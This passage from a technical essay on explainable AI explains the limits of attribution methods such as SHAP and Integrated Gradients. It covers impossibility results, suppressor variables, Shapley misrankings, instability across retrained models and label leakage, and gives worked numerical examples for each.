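2. Compute each reference twice with different random seeds or more steps, to find out how much the key changes by itself.
3. Build separate keys from at least three references that treat overlapping evidence differently, for instance leave-one-out, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Keep the region size the same, and add a key based on direct removal of whole regions.
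4. Score every explanation against every key, along with a random explanation. Mark the results where the explanation is a close relative of the reference.
5. For each pair of explanations, report the share of inputs on which one beats the other under each key. Resample the inputs to see whether the lead could be chance.

If the difference between two explanations is within the noise under every key, the evaluator can report a tie. The evaluator should not publish a single ranking if one explanation clearly leads under one key and the other clearly leads under another, if an explanation leads only under keys built with methods related to its own, or if the leading explanation doesn't beat the random one. The evaluator can still publish the results for each key separately, with a description of what that key measures.

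## What a high score cannot establish

Some conclusions don't follow even if every reference method ranks the same explanation first and the researcher computed all the scores correctly. Attribution scores don't contain the information those conclusions require.

### Behaviour near the input

Suppose two models each take a single feature t, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first is f(t) = t. The second rises as 3t until it reaches 1.5 at t = 0.5, then falls as 2 − t. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method (one whose scores sum to that change in output) gives t a score of 1. But a small increase in t from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, and a user can't tell from the score which model they have.

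Models can also behave identically near the input and get different scores. Suppose a model outputs 3t − 1 up to t = 0.5 and t after that. It matches f(t) = t around the input, but its score is 2 because it outputs −1 at the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a theorem about complete methods that are also *linear*. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a plain sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions. The theorem makes two assumptions:

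- The feature can vary continuously in an interval around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside this interval.
- The possible models include ones that show the behaviour in question inside the interval and continue in straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

A user wants to decide between two behaviours inside the interval, such as rising and falling, and applies some rule that turns the scores into a probability of answering "falling". The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of answering "rising" over all the models that rise. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "falling" over all the models that fall. The theorem states that for every rule

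specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The proof uses a rising model and a falling model with the same scores, as in the example above. If a rule outputs "falling" with probability p for those scores, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p. The two therefore sum to at most 1. A coin toss reaches that sum, with 0.5 on each, so no rule improves on guessing.

In 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten small networks for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the feature's score predicted either which direction raised the output or whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method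 did about as well as guessing. The image result applies less directly to a dataset of regions, because the features were single pixels, and changing one pixel slightly is very different from deleting a region.

The theorem also describes the worst case over a rich class of models. It doesn't apply to linear models, and the gradient gives correct answers to questions about sufficiently small changes. For an average case, Bilodeau and colleagues consider the models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution, and state that complete and linear methods get the sign wrong for at least a quarter of them. Their condition on the baseline doesn't quite guarantee this. With n = 2, the condition allows a baseline with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, which gives the wrong sign for about 30% of the models, but it also allows a single baseline value of 0.95, which gives the wrong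 sign for less than 1%.

A dataset builder therefore can't claim that strengthening a high-scoring region would raise the output, or that the output is insensitive to a region that scores zero. The recorded deletion results are still correct, because replacing t with the baseline does lower the output from 1 to 0 in both of the first two models.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether small changes to a feature matter, a researcher can try n random values of it. If the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε within a distance δ is

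1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. For ten pixels of a watermark that can all change together, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs to exceed a 90% detection rate, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. A deletion test takes one run because it tries one replacement instead of searching all the small changes.

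*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what can be learned about a model's behaviour on other inputs from an explanation of one. In the paper, an explanation is informative if the models consistent with it are, as a group, less able to fit random labels than the full set of possible models. SHAP values are not informative if the model could be any decision tree, but they are if the tree's depth is limited and the sample of labels is large enough. An input's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can match all of these outputs and still fit arbitrary labels elsewhere.

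Gradients are informative if they are bounded and change slowly. Gradients that are only bounded are informative when the explanation comes with a guaranteed limit on how much it varies within a stated distance. The proofs are for tabular data, and "any decision tree" covers far more trees than training is likely to produce. Still, they are a good reason not to infer a model's general behavior from the region stored for one photograph. That region can be correct for that photograph, but a claim about general behavior needs records from many photographs.

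### Features that cancel noise

A *suppressor variable* is unrelated to the label but helps a model predict it by removing noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better if it corrects blood pressure for age.

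In simplified units, let y be 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and let d be the effect of age. Blood pressure is x₁ = y + d, and the age feature is x₂ = d. The model f = x₁ − x₂ then recovers y exactly, although x₂ alone predicts no better than chance. Because the model is linear, leave-one-out, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input all give the same scores from a baseline of zero:

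| Patient | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Score of blood pressure | Score of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, older | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Ill, younger | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

For the younger patient, only age has a positive score, so a dataset that stores evidence for the prediction would keep age and leave out blood pressure.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the more general case in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. The best linear classifier then has weights in the ratio

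w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. If c = 0.9 and s₁ is 2.5 times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.25 times as large as that of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked feature wouldn't exclude it. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), had already found that many popular methods perform poorly when suppressors are present.

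Deletion tests don't filter out suppressors either. Setting the younger patient's age feature to zero changes the output from 1 to −2 and reverses the prediction. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather or an object that partly covers the subject could be suppressors in photographs.

The high score is correct about the model, which computes x₁ − x₂, so changing x₂ alone changes its output. But we can't infer from the score that age is related to the disease. As noted earlier, features that influence the prediction may not determine the label, and a dataset of influential regions only describes influence on the prediction.

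Haufe and colleagues object that even "the model uses age" can mislead, since this model uses age to make its output independent of age. If the patient were older, blood pressure would be higher too, and the output would stay the same. Similarly, if an auditor finds a high score for a protected attribute, such as sex, in a hiring model, this shows that editing the attribute alone would change the output, but not that the model uses the attribute as a sign of good or bad work.

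Some methods do exclude suppressors. The Pattern method scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is zero for age in this example. It suits claims about the data, but a dataset of influential regions built with it would omit a feature whose removal reverses the prediction.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) applies a similar distinction to Shapley values, where missing features can be filled in either at random from the data or to fit the visible features. It argues that the choice should depend on the application. Wilming and colleagues show that fitting the replacements to the visible features doesn't solve the suppressor problem. The suppressor still gets a non-zero score because it improves the prediction once the other feature is known.

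### When an irrelevant feature ranks first

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue that even exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly for a single prediction. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction.

In their example, a decision tree takes four binary features. It outputs 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 0, the output is 0. The values of the last three features together guarantee that output whatever the first feature is, and no smaller set does. The first feature is therefore irrelevant, yet its Shapley value of 0.1719 is larger in magnitude than the −0.1198 that each of the other three receives.

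The Shapley calculation averages over all possible values of the missing features. When nothing is known, the average output is 3/16. Learning that the first feature is 0 doubles it to 3/8, and the score of 0.1719 measures gains of this kind. There is no such gain once the other three features are known to be 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 61.72% of these functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one by absolute score for at least one input, and in 1.90% an irrelevant feature ranks first for at least one input. The problem is much rarer when counted by input. Their totals imply that an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for about 10% of all function-input pairs and ranks first for 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for any number of features.

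In the example, the sign of the score helps to exclude the irrelevant feature. Its score of 0.1719 pushes towards 1, so a dataset that stored only evidence for the actual prediction of 0 would select the three relevant features, whereas ranking by absolute score would select the irrelevant one. But signs aren't a reliable safeguard, since in 11.65% of the functions an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

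Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed for explaining models, but the example supports only the narrower claim that Shapley values don't measure relevance as they define it. A Shapley value measures an average effect over many combinations of features, while their definition of relevance is about what guarantees one particular output. A dataset builder can therefore say that the top Shapley region has a large average effect, but not that it belongs to a minimal reason for the prediction.

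Interventions come closer to testing relevance. In the example, changing the first feature leaves the output at 0, while changing any one of the others raises it to 1. But a deletion or insertion test on a photograph covers only the replacements the researcher tried, and a guarantee has to hold for every possible replacement.

### Training the same model again

Suppose two features are nearly identical in the data, such as two measurements of the same quantity. The models 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ then make almost the same predictions but rank the features in opposite orders. The random seed used in training may affect which model a researcher gets.

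*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when equally good models differ in which of two features they rely on more, no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, the same after retraining, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores sum to the output. The proof is that a fixed ranking has to put one of the two features first, so it is wrong about any equally good model that relies more on the other.

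For two interchangeable features, the order of importance flips in half of all retrainings. Gradient-boosted trees, which are trained one after another, can also exaggerate the difference in importance within each model. In an idealised version of this training, the feature that the first tree happens to use gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9, that is a factor of 5.3.

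Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models reduced ranking flips to below 1% but left interchangeable features tied.

Their rankings average importance over many inputs, so they don't directly show how much the influential regions of a single input differ between models. In 2026, *Signal or noise?* made that comparison for neural networks that classify electrocardiograms. The networks differed only in their random seeds and all performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged just 0.52. It was only 0.57 for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter. These figures don't separate real differences between the networks from noise in the attribution methods.

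If the networks rely on different regions, their datasets should differ, and each can be correct about its own network. But a dataset built for one network cannot be assumed to describe the next version, or any other network trained on the same data. To make a claim about the training procedure, researchers should build a dataset for each of several retrained models and report how often each region is selected. Averaging the scores before selecting regions would hide the differences between the models, and the result might describe none of them.

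### Selections that give away the answer

Most attribution methods score evidence for one chosen class, so the highest-scoring regions tend to leave out the evidence against it. In the four-region example, keeping only A and C gave an output of 9, while the complete image gave 8, because D was hidden. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital note containing the words "denies chest pain". A patient whose chance of readmission is 55% given the whole note might appear to have an 80% chance if the selection omits "denies".

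This problem is called *label leakage*. It is most serious when the researcher computes the scores for the true label, because the selection then depends on the label and can reveal it. A second model could infer the label from the positions of the selected words, just as a retrained model could recognise a dog from the shape of the removed region.

Jethani and colleagues proved that regions selected with the true label can predict that label better than the complete inputs do. They then tested seven common methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. For many of these methods, the top-ranked features predicted the label better than the complete input did. Errors in the separate model they trained to predict from partial inputs may explain part of this advantage. But the advantage was smaller or absent for methods designed to avoid label leakage, which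 suggests that leakage was the main cause.

Computing the attribution scores for the predicted class removes the average advantage, because the selection then depends only on the input. However, the selected regions can still make the predicted class look too likely for particular inputs. A second model's accuracy in predicting the class from these regions therefore doesn't show that they contain what the target model relied on. Readers also can't judge the target model's confidence from the regions, although they can still see which parts of the input favour the named class.

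The alternative that Jethani and colleagues propose is to value a set of features S by how well it preserves the probabilities of all the classes:

v(S) = −Σ_c p(c | full input) · ln [ p(c | full input) / p(c | S) ]

For the hospital note, a selection that keeps the chance of readmission at 55% gets the best possible value, 0, while one that raises it to 80% gets −0.16. A method that scores only the probability of "readmission" would rank the second selection higher.

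Methods based on this idea narrowly came first on the heart recordings, and also came first on the retinal photographs when the usual methods explained the predicted class. LIME and a version of SHAP did slightly better on the discharge summaries. Jethani and colleagues also point out that scores for a single class are still useful when that class is of interest for every input, as when asking which parts of a molecule make it likely to stop bacteria from growing.

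A dataset builder who keeps class-specific scores can reduce this problem by using the predicted class instead of the true label, and by storing the regions that count most strongly against the prediction as well as those that most support it. Users can also compare the recorded insertion result with the model's original output to see when the selected regions overstate the support for the prediction.
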